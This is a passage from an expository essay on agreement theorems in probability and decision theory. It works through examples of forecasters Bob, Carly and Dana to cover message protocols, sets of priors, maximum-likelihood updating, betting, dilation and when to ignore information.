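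For two people who keep answering each other, a version of the averaging step is enough to guarantee that they end up agreeing on the message. It requires that if the rule gives the same message for two sets of states that do not overlap, it also gives that message for the two sets combined. Krasucki credits this result to Jonathan Cave and Michael Bacharach. The rule for "likely" meets this condition, and Bob and Carly do agree on the word. The result does not guarantee agreement on the underlying probabilities, which in their case stay 0.3 apart.

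If the rule for choosing messages fails the test, two people may never even come to send the same message. Suppose Bob has already seen whether the river flooded, Carly has no information, and each can say only "I'm sure" or "I'm not sure". Bob would be sure whether or not it flooded, so his message tells Carly nothing about the flood. He keeps saying "I'm sure", and she keeps saying "I'm not sure".

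The order of speaking matters too. Krasucki calls a protocol *fair* if everyone's information can keep reaching everyone else, directly or through intermediaries. If Bob announces exact probabilities and Carly only listens, she moves to 0.8 while he stays at 0.9, because he never learns what she knows.

When three people pass messages privately around a ring, a fair protocol and a rule that passes the two-person test may not be enough for them to agree. Krasucki proved this with an example, and the following case shows how it can happen. A storm will hit one of four towns, each with equal probability. Towns 1, 2 and 3 are at the corners of an equilateral triangle, and town 4 is in the middle. Each forecaster works out the average position of the towns she still considers possible and names the district it falls in. The districts have straight borders and no dents, so if the averages of two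 separate groups of towns fall in one district, the average of all those towns does too. The rule therefore passes the test.

The borders are arranged like a pinwheel around a small central district that contains town 4:

- District X contains town 1 and the point halfway between towns 3 and 4.
- District Y contains town 2 and the point halfway between towns 1 and 4.
- District Z contains town 3 and the point halfway between towns 2 and 4.

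The storm is heading for town 4. Bob can't tell town 4 from town 1, Carly can't tell it from town 2, and a third forecaster, Dana, can't tell it from town 3. Each would know if the storm were heading for any other town. Bob reports only to Carly, Carly only to Dana, and Dana only to Bob.

Bob tells Carly "Y". Carly is wondering whether the storm is heading for town 2, but Bob would know if it were and would still say "Y", so she learns nothing and tells Dana "Z". Dana is wondering about town 3, but Carly would have said "Z" in that case too, so Dana learns nothing and tells Bob "X". Bob would also have heard "X" if the storm were heading for town 1, so he learns nothing either. The three keep repeating these messages around the ring forever, and the messages never match.

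If Bob could overhear Carly, the deadlock would end. She would have said "X" if the storm were heading for town 1, so he would infer from her "Z" that it is heading for town 4. According to Krasucki, public announcements restore the two-person result for groups of any size. Two-way private channels would also work here, because each pair could then apply the two-person argument.

For private messages in general, Krasucki imposes stronger conditions on rules whose messages are numbers. Under *weak convexity*, the number for two combined sets lies between the numbers for each, or equals one of them. This ensures consensus among three people but not always among four. Under *strong convexity*, the number for the combined set lies strictly between the two whenever they differ, which ensures consensus in groups of any size. Exact probabilities are strongly convex because the probability for the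 combined set is a weighted average that gives both sets positive weight. District names have no order, so one cannot lie between two others. Krasucki also found some yes-or-no reports that lead to consensus in groups of any size without being strongly convex.

Private channels also make conversations longer. For N people who exchange exact probabilities, Aaronson's bound is of order Nd²/(δε²) messages, where d is the most steps a message may need to get from one person to another. With ten people, d is 1 if they can all write to each other but 9 if each can write only to the next person in a ring, so the bound is 81 times as large for the ring.

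### Agreement and accuracy

Bob and Carly ended at 0.8, the probability they would have reached by showing each other their measurements. Nothing so far guarantees this. In the earlier four-state example, both stayed at 1/2 although pooling their evidence would have settled the question. The same thing happens with two fair coins. Bob sees one, Carly sees the other, and the hypothesis is that the two results differ. Each gives the hypothesis a probability of 1/2, whatever their own coin shows.

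Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found that cases in which announcements reveal nothing are rare when people announce exact probabilities. If each coin lands heads with probability 0.51, Bob's probability that the two coins differ is 0.49 after he sees heads and 0.51 after he sees tails, so announcing it exactly reveals his coin. Coarse words can hide this difference. At ε = 0.1, "medium" covers everything within 0.025 of the public estimate, which starts at 0.4998, so both people say "medium" whatever they have seen, and neither learns the other's coin. With coarse reports, this happens for a whole range of priors.

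The coins are an extreme case of what economists call complements, since each is worthless without the other. Frongillo and colleagues prove that agreement does imply accuracy when pieces of evidence are *substitutes*, meaning that each is worth less to someone who already has the other. They measure the worth of a piece of evidence by how much it reduces a forecast's mean squared error. Bob's coin is worth 1/4 to someone who has seen Carly's and nothing to someone who hasn't, which is the opposite of how substitutes behave.

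Their condition, *rectangle substitutes*, requires this comparison to hold both at the start and after any conversation has narrowed down what Bob and Carly may each have seen. If the condition holds and Bob and Carly agree to within ε in the squared sense, then the mean squared distance between each person's estimate and the pooled one is at most 10·ε^(1/3).

This bound is weak at the precision of ordinary speech, such as when two people have agreed only on a word. The mean squared distance can never exceed 0.25 anyway, so the theorem adds nothing until the typical gap between the two people is below about 0.8 percentage points. To guarantee a typical distance of 0.1 from the pooled estimate, they would have to agree to within about 0.006 percentage points. These are worst-case figures, and actual conversations may do much better.

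In general, two people can nearly agree for many rounds and then suddenly disagree. If their information is substitutable, they cannot drift far apart again once they are close, because they are then also close to the pooled estimate, and further information only brings them closer to it on average. They can also reach agreement by exchanging only about log(1/ε) bits.

The flood example narrowly fails the condition, because knowing the snow reduces the mean squared error by 0.0225 for someone who knows nothing about the soil and by 0.025 for someone who does. This does little harm, since Frongillo and colleagues show that a near miss adds only its own size, here 0.0025, to the bound. If the chance of a flood with thin snow and dry soil were 0.6 instead of 0.4, the two reductions would be equal and the condition would just hold. The reduction could not be smaller for someone who knows the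 soil, because the snow and the soil are independent in this example. One piece of evidence can make another partly redundant only if the two overlap, as they would if Bob and Carly had both measured snow on neighbouring slopes.

In *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, Neyman (2024) calls the condition strong but shows that it is not limited to a few isolated cases, since some of the examples that meet it still do after small changes. A familiar kind of evidence also meets the condition if error is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of the squared difference. This measure treats probabilities of 1 in 10 billion and 1 in 100 as far apart, although they differ by less than 0.01. Neyman shows that, under this measure, two pieces of evidence are substitutes whenever they are independent *given the outcome*. Two river gauges would be an example if each tends to read high before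 a flood and their errors are unrelated.

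## Forecasters who hold a set of priors

Some forecasters have no exact probability to report, and better wording cannot help them. A hydrologist whose gauge readings fit several models of the river, for example, can keep a prior for each model and assert only what they all imply.

### How a set of priors gives an interval

Kajii and Ui (2004), in *Incomplete Information Games with Multiple Priors*, describe two investors waiting for a firm's rating, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). From past experience, both know that a good rating (1 or 2) is as likely as a bad one (3 or 4), but not how the probability divides within either pair. Their set of priors therefore contains every distribution that gives {1,2} and {3,4} a probability of 0.5 each.

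One of the investors is good at spotting very bad firms and learns that the rating is not 4. If a prior gives probability x to a rating of 3, her posterior for a good rating under that prior is 0.5/(0.5 + x). The probability of a 4 varies across her priors, so x can be anything from 0 to 0.5, and her posteriors run from 0.5 to 1.

This method, which applies Bayes' rule to every prior in the set and drops none of them, is called full Bayesian updating.

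Kajii and Ui give another reason for holding a set of priors. A prior has to cover what other people know and how they reason, as well as the facts, and someone with exact probabilities for the facts may have only vague ideas about the rest.

Two forecasters with sets of posteriors partially agree if the sets have at least one number in common, and fully agree if the sets are identical. Aumann's theorem extends to partial agreement if the sets of priors meet certain conditions.

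### When the intervals must overlap

The proof in *Agreeing to Disagree with Multiple Priors* (Carvajal and Correia-da-Silva, 2010) uses a lemma about one person. Let M again be the set of states the ant can reach from the true one, and suppose it is common knowledge that Bob's set of posteriors for A is Q. Then for every prior p in Bob's set, the probability of A conditional on M lies between the bottom and top of Q.

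The proof applies the averaging argument for ranges to one prior p at a time. For each of Bob's cells Bⱼ in M, p(A | Bⱼ) belongs to Q. These values may differ from cell to cell, but p(A | M) is an average of them, so it lies between Q's bottom and top.

Their agreement theorem assumes that the two sets of priors share at least one prior. It also assumes that each set is closed (it includes its boundary) and connected (here, one can move gradually from any prior in the set to any other without leaving it). Every prior must give positive probability to every combination of one of Bob's cells and one of Carly's that can occur together. Under these assumptions, if both sets of posteriors are common knowledge, they overlap.

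To see why, suppose the prior moves gradually through Bob's set. His posterior for A in a given cell also changes gradually, because the probability of the cell never reaches zero, so his posteriors fill an interval. If Carly also holds a prior p from Bob's set, then by the lemma p(A | M) lies between the ends of Bob's interval and is therefore in it. The same reasoning applies to Carly's interval, so both of them accept p(A | M) as a probability for A.

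If the sets are closed, the intervals include their end points. The argument does not depend on this assumption, because an average of numbers in an interval lies in that interval whether or not it includes its end points.

Kajii and Ui proved a more limited version that assumes everyone has the same set of priors and the posteriors form closed intervals. Carvajal and Correia-da-Silva require only one prior in common, and they replace the condition on the posteriors with one on the priors.

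*Interim Efficient Allocations under Uncertainty* (Kajii and Ui, 2007) gives another version, which needs no shared prior and allows any updating rule. It starts from the posteriors and works back to the priors that could have produced them. Kajii and Ui call a prior *compatible* with Bob's posteriors if conditioning it on any of his cells gives a distribution that he accepts in that cell. If some prior is compatible with everyone's posteriors, and each person's interval for A is the same in every state, then any two of the intervals overlap.

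One of their examples can be read as a forecast about a storm that will hit either the western or the eastern valley. All of Bob's priors give 1/6 to a flood in the west and 1/6 to a flood in the east. They give the other 2/3 to a storm without a flood, and can divide it between the valleys in any way that gives each a probability of at least 1/6. Carly has a single prior, which gives 1/8 to a flood in each valley and 3/8 to a storm without a flood in each. They share no prior, since Bob puts the probability of a flood at 1/3 and Carly puts it at 1/4.

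Bob then learns which valley the storm will hit. If it is the west, his posterior for a flood is (1/6)/(1/6 + x), where x is the prior probability of a western storm without a flood. Because x can be anything from 1/6 to 1/2, his interval runs from 1/4 to 1/2, and he gets the same interval if it is the east. Carly's prior gives a flood a probability of 1/4 whichever valley the storm hits. That value is now in Bob's interval, although her prior was never in his set. Two forecasters whose intervals overlap may therefore have started with no prior in common.

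### A set with a gap

Carvajal and Correia-da-Silva show that partial agreement can fail when the set of priors is not connected. Their counterexample has four states and two priors. It could describe a sluice gate with an indicator lamp, where nobody remembers whether a lit lamp means "open" or "shut".

| State | Lamp | Gate | Prior if lit means shut | Prior if lit means open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
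| 1 | lit | shut | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | lit | open | 0 | 1/2 |
| 3 | off | open | 1/2 | 0 |
| 4 | off | shut | 0 | 1/2 |

Bob and Carly both hold exactly these two priors. Bob sees whether the lamp is lit. Either way, the gate is certainly open under one prior and certainly shut under the other, so his posteriors for "open" are 0 and 1. Carly does not see the lamp, and her posterior is 1/2 under both priors. It is therefore common knowledge that Bob's set of posteriors is {0, 1} and Carly's is {1/2}, and the two sets have no number in common.

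The lemma still holds, because 1/2 lies between 0 and 1. But the step from "between the ends of Bob's set" to "in Bob's set" fails, because the set contains only its ends.

If Bob also admits every mixture of his two priors, his posteriors run from 0 to 1 and include Carly's 1/2. For example, a prior under which lit means open with probability 0.3 gives him a posterior of 0.3 when the lamp is lit and 0.7 when it is off. Someone who doesn't know how the lamp works has little reason to exclude these mixtures, but a forecaster who runs two models and reports one figure from each ends up with a set like Bob's original one.

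### Keeping only the priors that fit best

Full Bayesian updating can leave very wide intervals, because it keeps even the priors that gave a low probability to what the forecaster has since learned. Under maximum-likelihood updating, she keeps only the priors that gave her information the highest probability and applies Bayes' rule to those. The investor who learned that the rating is not 4 would keep only the priors under which a 4 was impossible. Her posterior for a good rating would then be 0.5 instead of an interval from 0.5 to 1.

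This precision can end the forecasters' agreement. Another example from Kajii and Ui's 2007 paper fits the same storm. Bob and Carly both hold the set of priors that Bob held in the earlier example. Bob learns the valley, and Carly learns nothing.

| Valley Bob learns | No-flood probabilities in the prior he keeps | Probability of that valley | His posterior for a flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| West | west 1/2, east 1/6 | 2/3 | (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4 |
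| East | west 1/6, east 1/2 | 2/3 | (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4 |

Carly has no information to test the priors against, so she keeps them all, and each gives a flood a probability of 1/3. It is common knowledge that Bob's probability is 1/4 and Carly's is 1/3, although they started with the same closed and connected set of priors. Under full Bayesian updating, Bob's interval would have been 1/4 to 1/2, which contains Carly's 1/3.

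The averaging step fails here because it requires a single prior across all of Bob's cells, and Bob uses different priors in different cells. No prior in the set gives a flood a probability of 1/4 in both valleys. A prior that did would have to give a storm without a flood a probability of 1/2 in each valley, which would leave no probability for floods.

Bob can also lose money this way. Before he learns which valley it is, he would pay 0.32 for a ticket that pays 1 if there is a flood. Afterwards he would sell it for 0.26, whichever valley it is, so he is sure to lose 0.06.

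Carvajal and Correia-da-Silva restore agreement for maximum-likelihood updating by adding three conditions. The sets of priors must be convex, meaning that each set includes every mixture of its members. It must be common knowledge which priors each person keeps, and the two people must keep at least one prior in common. The example of Bob and Carly fails the common-knowledge condition because Carly does not know which prior Bob has kept.

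Even if the two forecasters keep the same prior in the true state, their disagreement can be common knowledge. In an example of Carvajal and Correia-da-Silva's, a storm could hit any of nine towns. The towns form three groups, {1,2,3}, {4,6,8} and {5,7,9}. Within a group each town is equally likely, but the probabilities of the groups are unknown. The storm is heading for town 2. Bob learns that it will hit 1, 2 or 3, and Carly learns that it will hit 2, 3 or 5. Both keep only the prior that gives the first group probability 1. They forecast whether the storm will hit 2, 3, 6, 7, 8 or 9. Bob gives this a probability of 2/3, and Carly, who has ruled out town 1, gives it 1. In every state except 2 and 3, at least one of them would keep other priors, but Bob's posterior is 2/3 and Carly's is 1 in all nine states, so their disagreement is common knowledge.

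People can disagree this way even with identical information. Suppose Bob and Carly read the same gauge, and the only prior they share gives it almost no chance of working. Their other priors give it a better chance, but if it works, Bob's make A more likely and Carly's make A less likely. If the gauge does work, both drop the shared prior because it made that outcome so improbable. When small probabilities replace the zeros in Carvajal and Correia-da-Silva's version of this case, Bob can end with a probability of 0.98 for A and Carly with 0.02. Under full updating, which keeps every prior, Bob's range would be 0.5–0.98 and Carly's 0.02–0.5, meeting at the value from the shared prior.

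None of this can happen when all the priors in a forecaster's set agree on the probability of each of her cells. Whatever she learns, the priors fit it equally well, so she keeps them all and maximum-likelihood updating becomes full Bayesian updating.

### What overlap means for bets

Two people who assign different exact probabilities to an event can always find a bet that both expect to gain from. Whether people with sets of priors can do so depends on how they make decisions. *Unanimity and the aggregation of multiple prior opinions* (Hill, 2012) calls the maxmin model arguably the simplest for sets of priors. In this model, a person judges an option by its lowest expected value under any of her priors, so she accepts a bet only if she expects to gain under all of them.

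*Agreeable Bets with Multiple Priors* (Kajii and Ui, 2004) builds on a result that Billot, Chateauneuf, Gilboa and Tallon published in 2000. If two such forecasters have closed and convex sets of priors, there is a trade that both want exactly when the sets have no prior in common. A trade here is any schedule of payments between them that depends on the state. If the sets share a prior, the forecasters cannot both expect to gain under it, because one gains what the other loses. If the sets do not meet, a plane separates them, and its slope gives the payments.

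The condition for a bet on a single event is stricter. Kajii and Ui prove that Bob and Carly can agree on such a bet exactly when the top of one's interval for the event is below the bottom of the other's. Partial agreement on A therefore means no bet on A appeals to both. In the storm example with full updating, Bob would buy a flood ticket only below 0.25 and sell only above 0.5, while Carly would buy below 1/3 and sell above it, so no price suits both. With maximum-likelihood updating, Bob would sell at 0.3 and Carly would buy.

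Intervals can overlap for every event even though the two people share no prior. Kajii and Ui's example has three states. Carly's only prior is (0.3, 0.25, 0.45), and Bob's priors are the mixtures of (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.6).

| Event | Bob's interval | Carly's probability |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.3 |
| State 2 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.25 |
| State 3 | 0.2–0.6 | 0.45 |

The same is true of the events that combine two states, so no bet on an event is possible. But states 1 and 2 are equally likely under all of Bob's priors and not under Carly's. Suppose Bob pays Carly 0.975 in state 1, and she pays him 1.025 in state 2 and 0.025 in state 3. Each then expects to gain 0.025 under every prior they hold. Comparing two forecasters' intervals one event at a time would not reveal this disagreement.

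For some sets of priors, two people who can agree on a trade can also agree on a bet. This holds if each person's set consists of all the priors that give every event E at least a minimum probability v(E), and these minimums are convex, meaning that v(E) + v(F) ≤ v(E ∩ F) + v(E ∪ F) for any two events E and F. Kajii and Ui show that whenever two such sets are disjoint, the two people can bet on some event.

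Two forecasters may also act differently when there is no bet between them. In the 2004 paper on games, Kajii and Ui describe an event E to which everyone at first gives the same exact probability, here 0.1. E consists of two states with probability 0.05 each, and the remaining 0.9 lies in two blocks of 0.45. Nobody knows how the probability of either block divides between its two parts, a and b. Bob learns that he is in either a particular E state or a particular block, so he still gives E exactly 0.1. Carly learns that she is in a cell containing one E state and one part of each block. Those parts could have a total probability anywhere from 0 to 0.9, so her interval for E runs from 0.05/0.95, or about 0.05, to 1. Her interval widens in this way whichever cell she is in, which is called dilation.

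Bob's 0.1 lies inside Carly's interval, so they partially agree. But they value a gamble that pays 1 if E is false and loses 2 if E is true very differently. Bob values it at 0.7. Carly judges it by the possibility that E is certain, so she values it at −2 and refuses it, although she would have accepted it before she learned anything.

People who already have something at stake may trade even when their intervals overlap. In the storm example with a common set of priors and full updating, suppose Bob will have 1 after a flood and 3 otherwise, while Carly will have 3 after a flood and 1 otherwise. Before Bob knows the valley, both give a flood a probability of exactly 1/3 and have no reason to trade. Once he knows it, his interval is 1/4 to 1/2, and his worst case is a flood probability of 1/2. He would now agree to pay Carly 0.2 if there is no flood and receive 0.3 from her if there is one,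 because this raises his worst expected value from 2 to 2.05. Carly, still at 1/3, also gains. Kajii and Ui use these holdings in their 2007 paper to show that people who follow the maxmin rule may trade after receiving private information even if they had no reason to trade before.

They also consider Truman Bewley's stricter rule, under which people change their position only if doing so is an improvement under every prior. Bob would then refuse the insurance, because he expects to lose money on it if the flood probability is 1/4. Kajii and Ui prove that if people follow Bewley's rule and update all their priors, private information never gives them a reason to trade if they had none before.

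### Numbers that need not add up

Some models of ambiguity replace the set of priors with a *capacity*, which assigns each event a single number but does not require the numbers for an event and its opposite to add up to 1. For example, a capacity can assign each event the lowest probability that any prior in the set gives it. In the storm case with the larger set of priors, that number is 1/3 for each valley, and the two add up to only 2/3. The Choquet expectation is the average of a quantity calculated with a capacity.

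The averaging step can fail for capacities, because the number for a union may differ from the sum of the numbers for its parts. Dominiak and Lefort (2015), in *“Agreeing to disagree” type results under ambiguity*, show that agreement returns if the forecasters' cells are all *unambiguous* events. Under Klaus Nehring's definition, which they use, the number for any event is then the sum of the numbers for its parts inside and outside the cell. The numbers can again be added up over cells, so people with a common capacity cannot have common knowledge of different posteriors or of different Choquet expectations. Conversely, agreement on Choquet expectations requires unambiguous cells, but agreement on posteriors alone does not. In the storm example, the flood has an exact probability, but the valley, which Bob learns about, is ambiguous.

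Dominiak and Lefort also prove an agreement theorem for *neo-additive* beliefs, a simple kind of capacity. Suppose a forecaster gives a weight of 1 − δ to one probability distribution π and can say nothing about the remaining δ. Her interval for an event A runs from (1 − δ)π(A) to (1 − δ)π(A) + δ. Her neo-additive belief in A is the number a fixed fraction of the way up this interval, and the fraction is smaller the more cautious she is.

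Whether two such forecasters agree depends on how they update. Let δ be 0.2 and π(A) be 0.75, and suppose Bob and Carly both report the bottom of their interval. Carly learns nothing and reports 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. Bob has two cells, each with probability 1/2 under π, and A has probability 0.75 in both. If he updates every prior in the set, he must allow for one that puts the unexplained 0.2 entirely in his cell and outside A. He then reports 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 in either cell, so it is common knowledge that his report differs from Carly's. If he instead updates only π and leaves δ at 0.2, he reports 0.6, as Carly does. Aumann's proof then applies to their posteriors under π, and because they use the same δ, equal posteriors give equal reports.

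Ambiguity can also prevent people from reaching consensus through communication. In *Communication under Ambiguity*, Dominiak and Gersbach (2024) find that communication free of ambiguity is always enough for consensus. It is also necessary when people communicate privately and nobody is left out, but not when they speak in public. Dominiak and Gersbach offer ambiguity as an explanation of why economic forecasters keep disagreeing. Different initial priors would have the same effect, so we cannot tell from persistent disagreement alone which explanation is right.

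## When more information widens the interval

Ambiguity can keep two forecasters in disagreement even if they share a set of priors and update every prior in it, because the answer to a question can leave one of them with a wider interval than she had before she asked.

### A coin tied to a river

Suppose someone has tossed a fair coin, and a river may have flooded overnight. H is the event that the coin landed heads, and E is the event that the river flooded. The two are independent. The probability of a flood, θ, could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9, so Bob and Carly both hold a set with one prior for each value of θ. Each prior divides its probability as follows:

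| | Flood | No flood |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.5θ | 0.5(1 − θ) |
| Tails | 0.5θ | 0.5(1 − θ) |

Dana has seen both the coin and the river. She tells Bob only whether H and E have the same truth value, answering "same" or "different". Carly knows about this arrangement but doesn't hear the answer.

Under every prior, "same" has a probability of 0.5θ + 0.5(1 − θ) = 0.5. If Bob hears "same", his posterior for heads is 0.5θ/0.5 = θ. If he hears "different", his posterior is 1 − θ. Both θ and 1 − θ range from 0.1 to 0.9, so whichever word Dana says, Bob's probability for heads widens from exactly 0.5 to the interval from 0.1 to 0.9.

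This is called dilation, and a question dilates a hypothesis if every possible answer would widen the forecaster's interval for it. Dana's question also meets the strict definition in Pedersen and Wheeler's *Demystifying Dilation*, under which every answer must lower the bottom of the interval and raise the top.

Carly stays at 0.5. Her probability and Bob's interval are the same in every state, so both are common knowledge. The two partially agree, because 0.5 lies in Bob's interval, but their sets of posteriors never coincide. Exchanging probabilities won't change this, since Bob would announce 0.1–0.9 after either answer. If he told Carly the answer itself, she would move to 0.1–0.9 too, and they would agree fully.

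Dana's answer of "same" widens Bob's interval for the coin because it means the coin shows heads exactly if the river flooded. Bob must therefore be as unsure of the coin as he is of the flood. The largest difference between any two of his priors is still 0.8, but it now applies to the coin as well as the flood.

Dilation is not simply the reverse of the long-run process in which Bayesians' opinions merge as they share more evidence. Stewart and Nielsen (2022) object to that description in *Distention for Sets of Probabilities* because merging is measured by the largest difference over all events, whereas dilation is measured by the interval for one event.

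### Without dilation, the intervals match

Zhang, Liu and Seidenfeld (2018), in *Agreeing to disagree and dilation*, studied forecasters like Bob and Carly who share a set of priors, apply Bayes' rule to every prior, and announce their posteriors in turn until the announcements give no new information. They proved that if the lower or upper ends of the forecasters' intervals for an event A still differ, then what one forecaster learned has dilated A.

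For the proof, let M again be the set of states that the ant can reach from the true one. Imagine an observer who has the same set of priors but knows only that the state is in M. Because the conversation has finished, Bob's interval is common knowledge. It therefore has the same bottom, l₁, and top, u₁, in each of his cells in M.

Carvajal and Correia-da-Silva's lemma implies that the probability of A conditional on M is between l₁ and u₁ under every prior in the set, so the observer's whole interval lies inside Bob's. The same argument shows that it also lies inside Carly's, which runs from l₂ to u₂.

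Now suppose the bottoms differ and Bob's is lower, so l₁ < l₂. The observer's interval starts at l₂ or higher, and therefore above l₁. Whichever cell Bob is in, his information has lowered the bottom of his interval below the observer's without lowering the top, so it has dilated A. The same argument applies to the tops with the directions reversed.

If neither forecaster's information dilates A, both intervals must equal the observer's. The forecasters' sets of posteriors could still differ, because two sets can have the same endpoints but different points between them. Zhang and colleagues rule this out with topological assumptions. It is enough that the common set of priors is closed and connected and that every prior gives each cell a positive probability. Each set of posteriors is then a closed interval, so without dilation the two sets are identical.

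Aumann's theorem covers the case where the set of priors has only one member. Every posterior probability is then a single number, so new information can't widen an interval.

Some of the earlier disagreements were also cases of dilation. Under full updating, Bob's probability of a flood in the storm example went from exactly 1/3 to an interval of 1/4 to 1/2, whichever valley he heard about. In the indicator lamp example, his probability went from exactly 1/2 to the pair 0 and 1. The theorem doesn't cover maximum-likelihood updating, which left Bob at exactly 1/4 and Carly at exactly 1/3. Dilation doesn't always prevent agreement, since Bob and Carly would have the same interval if both heard Dana's answer.

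### Priors that cannot dilate

Some sets of priors rule out dilation whatever the question. Zhang and colleagues use their theorem to prove full agreement for one such kind, the *density-ratio class*. It starts from a reference distribution q and a factor k of at least 1, and contains every prior p such that

p(s)/p(t) ≤ k · q(s)/q(t) for all states s and t.

A forecaster with this set has a best guess about how much more likely one state is than another, and she accepts that this guess may be wrong by a factor of up to k in either direction.

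Suppose that A has a probability of x under q in the cell she is in. The prior least favourable to A multiplies the weight of every state outside A by k, and the most favourable one does the same for every state inside A. Her interval therefore runs

from x/(x + k(1 − x)) to kx/(kx + 1 − x).

Both ends of her interval rise and fall with x, so the bottom could fall in every cell only if x did. But x cannot fall in every cell, because q is a single distribution and the values of x in the cells therefore average to its value before she learned her cell. For the same reason, the top cannot rise in every cell.

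The earlier nine-state conversation provides an example. Bob's cells are {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} and {7,8,9}, Carly's are {1,2,3,4}, {5,6,7,8} and {9}, the hypothesis is {3,4}, and the true state is 1. Suppose q gives the nine states equal probability and k is 2.

| Step | Speaker | Interval announced | States still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bob | [1/5, 1/2] | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| 2 | Carly | [1/3, 2/3] | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
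| 3 | Bob | [1/5, 1/2] | 1, 2, 3 |
| 4 | Carly | [1/5, 1/2] | 1, 2, 3 |

Each announcement rules out the same states as it did with exact probabilities, but the two forecasters now agree on the interval from 1/5 to 1/2 instead of on 1/3.

Intervals of this kind can still get wider. Before Bob learned his cell, his interval for the hypothesis ran from 1/8 to 4/11, a width of about 0.24. Afterwards the width was 0.3, though both endpoints had risen. If his cell had been {7,8,9}, his interval would have shrunk to the single value 0.

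Density-ratio priors avoid dilation, but when k is greater than 1, they give exact probabilities only to events that are certain or impossible. They therefore cannot describe someone who knows that a coin is fair but knows little about a river. For the probability of a flood to range from 0.1 to 0.9 around a reference value of 0.5, k must be 9. The probability of heads would then also range from 0.1 to 0.9 before Dana said anything. These priors suit a forecaster who is about equally unsure of everything, but dilation arises when someone combines a well-known chance with a poorly known one.

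### No question is sure to narrow the range

The opposite of dilation would occur if every possible answer to a question narrowed the interval. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) calls this contraction and argues that it should be just as unsettling as dilation. If every answer would rule out the same values, it is hard to see why the forecaster considered them possible before she asked.

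In *Constriction for Sets of Probabilities*, Caprio and Seidenfeld (2023) use "constriction" for cases where both ends of the interval move inward whatever the answer. They prove that updating every prior by Bayes' rule cannot produce it if the range of prior probabilities includes its ends. The prior that gives A its lowest probability has posteriors that average to that probability across the possible answers. At least one answer therefore leaves its posterior no higher than before, so the bottom of the interval does not rise. The same argument applies to the top.

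There is an exception if the range excludes its ends and the question has infinitely many possible answers. Caprio and Seidenfeld give an example in which the probability of A lies strictly between 0.4 and 0.6, and every answer replaces this range with an exact number inside it. Even then, the possible numbers come arbitrarily close to 0.4 and 0.6, so there is no fixed part of the range that every answer removes.

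A forecaster can know in advance that an answer will widen her interval, but ordinarily she can't know in advance that an answer will narrow it.

Caprio and Seidenfeld apply this to a group of people with exact probabilities who talk until they agree, as in Aumann's framework. They define the group's range as running from the lowest to the highest opinion after everyone has received private information. Each later exchange is then a Bayesian update, so the consensus cannot always fall strictly inside the range. In the nine-state example with exact probabilities, Bob starts at 1/3 and Carly at 1/2. They agree on 1/3, the bottom of the range, in state 1 and on 1, which is above the range, in state 4.

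"Always" has to cover every case the speaker thinks possible before she hears the other person. In Aumann's example of a coin of unknown bias, one person sees heads and estimates 2/3, the other sees tails and estimates 1/3, and both move to 1/2 after they talk. But the person at 2/3 could not have been sure that her estimate would fall, because the other person might also have seen heads, and both would then have moved up to 3/4.

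In Morris DeGroot's model of consensus, each person repeatedly replaces her forecast with a weighted average of everyone's forecasts, including her own. The group's range can never grow, and Caprio and Seidenfeld use the model as an example of how people can narrow it without conditioning. Under a mild condition on the weights, everyone converges on one number within the original range. But averaging treats identical forecasts as if they rested on the same evidence, so two people who had each seen heads would stay at 2/3, although their combined evidence supports 3/4.

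### Whether to ignore the answer

I. J. Good showed in 1967 that, under certain assumptions, someone with exact probabilities never expects to lose from free information and may expect to gain. Dilation appears to break this rule. Suppose someone offers Bob, for 0.4, a ticket that pays 1 if the coin landed heads. If Bob follows the maxmin rule, he buys the ticket before hearing Dana's answer, because he expects to gain 0.1 under every prior. After either answer, his lowest probability for heads is 0.1, which gives an expected loss of 0.3, so he refuses. Since he can foresee this, he would pay up to 0.1 for Dana to stay silent until he has bought the ticket.

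Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, examine two possible remedies, restricting the sets of priors that a reasonable person may hold and changing the updating rule. Density-ratio priors are one such restriction. Maximum-likelihood updating makes no difference here, because every prior gives each answer a probability of 0.5. The *geometric rule* makes no difference either. It divides the lowest probability of "heads and this answer" by the lowest probability of the answer, which gives 0.05/0.5, or 0.1 again. A rule that keeps Bob at 0.5 has to ignore Dana's answer.

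According to Pedersen and Wheeler, Henry Kyburg avoids dilation in his theory of evidential probability by always choosing the most unambiguously precise estimate available. For the coin, this is 0.5, which is more precise than the interval 0.1–0.9 and lies inside it.

In Isaac Levi's counterexample to Kyburg, a forecaster knows that Petersen is a Swede who lives in Malmö, that 90% of Swedes are Protestants, and that the share in Malmö is 85%, 91% or 95%. Kyburg's rule keeps her probability that Petersen is a Protestant at 0.9, even though she knows that the share in Malmö is not 90%. To get 0.9 by conditioning on his address, she would have to weight the three possible shares so that they average 90%, and she has no evidence for any particular weights.

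The same objection applies to the coin. After hearing "same", someone with exact probabilities for the possible values of θ would give heads a probability equal to her expected value of θ. She would therefore be right to stay at 0.5 if that expected value were 0.5. Kyburg's rule gives Bob the same forecast, although he has no such expectation.

Grünwald and Halpern (2004), in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, justify ignoring information by the results of doing so. In their example, a doctor must decide whether a patient has flu or tuberculosis and then learns the patient's address. She knows how likely each disease is overall but not how either is related to neighbourhood, so her set of priors contains every joint distribution of disease and address that fits the overall figures. When she conditions on the address, whatever it is, the probability of tuberculosis dilates to the full range from 0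 to 1.

Suppose the overall probability of tuberculosis is 1/3 and all wrong diagnoses are equally bad. If the doctor ignores the address, she diagnoses flu and is wrong with probability 1/3, however the diseases are distributed. If she updates every prior and then minimises her worst-case expected loss, she has to choose at random and is wrong half the time. Ignoring the address therefore reduces her probability of error by 1/6 under every prior in her set.

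Grünwald and Halpern prove that no rule based on the address has a better worst case than ignoring it. This is because one distribution in the set makes the disease independent of the address, and under that distribution every rule is wrong at least a third of the time. The same argument applies to Bob if the terms of his bet are fixed, because Dana's answer is irrelevant to the coin under the prior with θ = 0.5.

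The proof assumes that the doctor has no probabilities for the distributions in her set, that the set contains every distribution with the right overall figures, and that the harm from an error does not depend on the address.

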